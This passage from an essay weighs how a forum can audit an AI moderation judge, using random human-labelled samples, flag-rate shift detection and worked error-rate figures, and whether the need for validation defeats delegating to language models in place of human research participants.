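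In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof allows the examples to follow any pattern, whereas human behaviour is much more structured. A person's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. Computer scientists have long known that some arbitrary patterns are unlearnable, but this doesn't show that human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would imply that learning to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test set, is intractable, yet computers can do it.

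The objection seems decisive against the proof as a result about human behaviour. But even a repaired proof would be of little use to the forum. It would show that the judge differs from people on some inputs, which any agreement score below 1 already shows, but not how often such inputs occur among the forum's posts or how serious the mistakes are. The judge only has to give one of two verdicts on a limited range of posts, and the forum's moderators can measure how well it does that. The argument is more relevant to sweeping claims, such as the claim by Centaur's makers that it can simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

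### Catching errors later

A forum that uses deferral can easily miss the judge's worst mistakes, because moderators see the posts the judge passes on but not its confident errors. Complaints reveal only some of these errors, since a user whose harmless post is removed may appeal, but a user who posts a threat that the judge misses has no reason to. The forum therefore needs moderators to regularly label a random sample of the posts that the judge decided alone.

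Suppose the AI judge decides 90,000 posts a month with an error rate of 1%, and moderators audit 300 of those decisions. The forum investigates if they find seven or more errors. While the error rate stays at 1%, about 3% of months produce a false alarm. If the rate jumps to 5%, the forum has a 99% chance of detecting the change within a month. If it only doubles to 2%, the chance is about 39% each month, so the forum may take months to notice.

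Even an audit that catches a problem quickly does so after some harm has occurred. In a month at a 5% error rate, the judge would make 4,500 wrong decisions instead of 900. A forum can restore posts it wrongly removed, but a hospital can't reallocate a kidney after transplanting it. When errors are irreversible, an audit can limit how long the problem lasts but can't help the people already affected.

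A random audit is also bad at detecting missed threats, because a sample of 300 contains few harmful posts. Labelling extra user-reported posts and weighting the results, as before, would help.

A change in how often the model chooses each label can warn of a shift in the base rate, and checking for it requires no human labels. Saeed and colleagues tested this check on streams of decisions, where it detected 95% to 99% of the more extreme shifts after about 36 cases. Detectors based on the model's confidence or on the content of the inputs almost never detected a shift, because each case still looked ordinary.

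Those changes were large. If the forum's share of harmful posts rose from 1% to 5%, the 0.9 judge would flag 14% of posts instead of 10.8%, and the forum would need about 800 posts to detect the increase reliably. At 100,000 posts a month, that takes about six hours. A rise in the flag rate shows that something has changed, but moderators still have to find out whether the judge is making more mistakes.

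### Whether checking uses up the savings

Some researchers think the need for human checks defeats the purpose of delegating. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, a response to Dillion and colleagues' correlation of 0.95. They imagine giving a model a new moral scenario and getting a surprising answer. People might really judge the scenario that way, or the model might have reacted to some irrelevant detail, and researchers can't tell which without asking people.

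Harding and colleagues accept that a model's answer can be weak evidence, but not that it can replace experimental data. They also argue that better models won't solve the problem, because training data reflect past opinion while moral views keep changing, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes towards LGBT issues did in the 2000s.

Schröder and colleagues go further and say that researchers must validate language models against human responses for every new application. They also credit Harding and colleagues with the argument that, since researchers need human data for the validation anyway, they could use those data instead of the model's output.

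The case against delegating to the model is convincing for a typical psychology experiment. Suppose a researcher has 30 new scenarios. Showing at 95% confidence that a model disagrees with people on at most 5% of cases of that kind takes 59 random cases, even if there are no disagreements. Since the researcher has only 30, it would be better to put them all to people, and the model's answers would then be unnecessary. Experiments also usually aim to learn about a situation nobody has tested, where past agreement is least informative.

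That argument is much less convincing when one kind of case recurs in large numbers. The same 59 labels would be enough for a forum with 100,000 posts, and even a monthly audit of 300 posts would cover only 0.3% of them. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1 around a corrected rate, provided the AI has judged enough cases. This example is favourable because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below zero.

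An audit also requires less of the model than replacing people in an experiment does. *Validating language models as study participants*, a post about a paper written with David Broska, Huaman Sun and Aaron Shaw, describes "heuristic" validation as an attempt to establish that simulated and real human behaviour are interchangeable. A forum can use a judge that isn't interchangeable with a moderator, as long as it knows how often the judge errs, in which direction and with what consequences. It can learn this from human labels on a random sample of cases, even if the judge is mediocre.

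Harding and colleagues' point about changing opinions still applies to the forum, since moderators' standards can change and only new labels would show the change. So the forum can hand over most of its decisions, but it has to keep paying moderators to label new posts for as long as it uses the judge.
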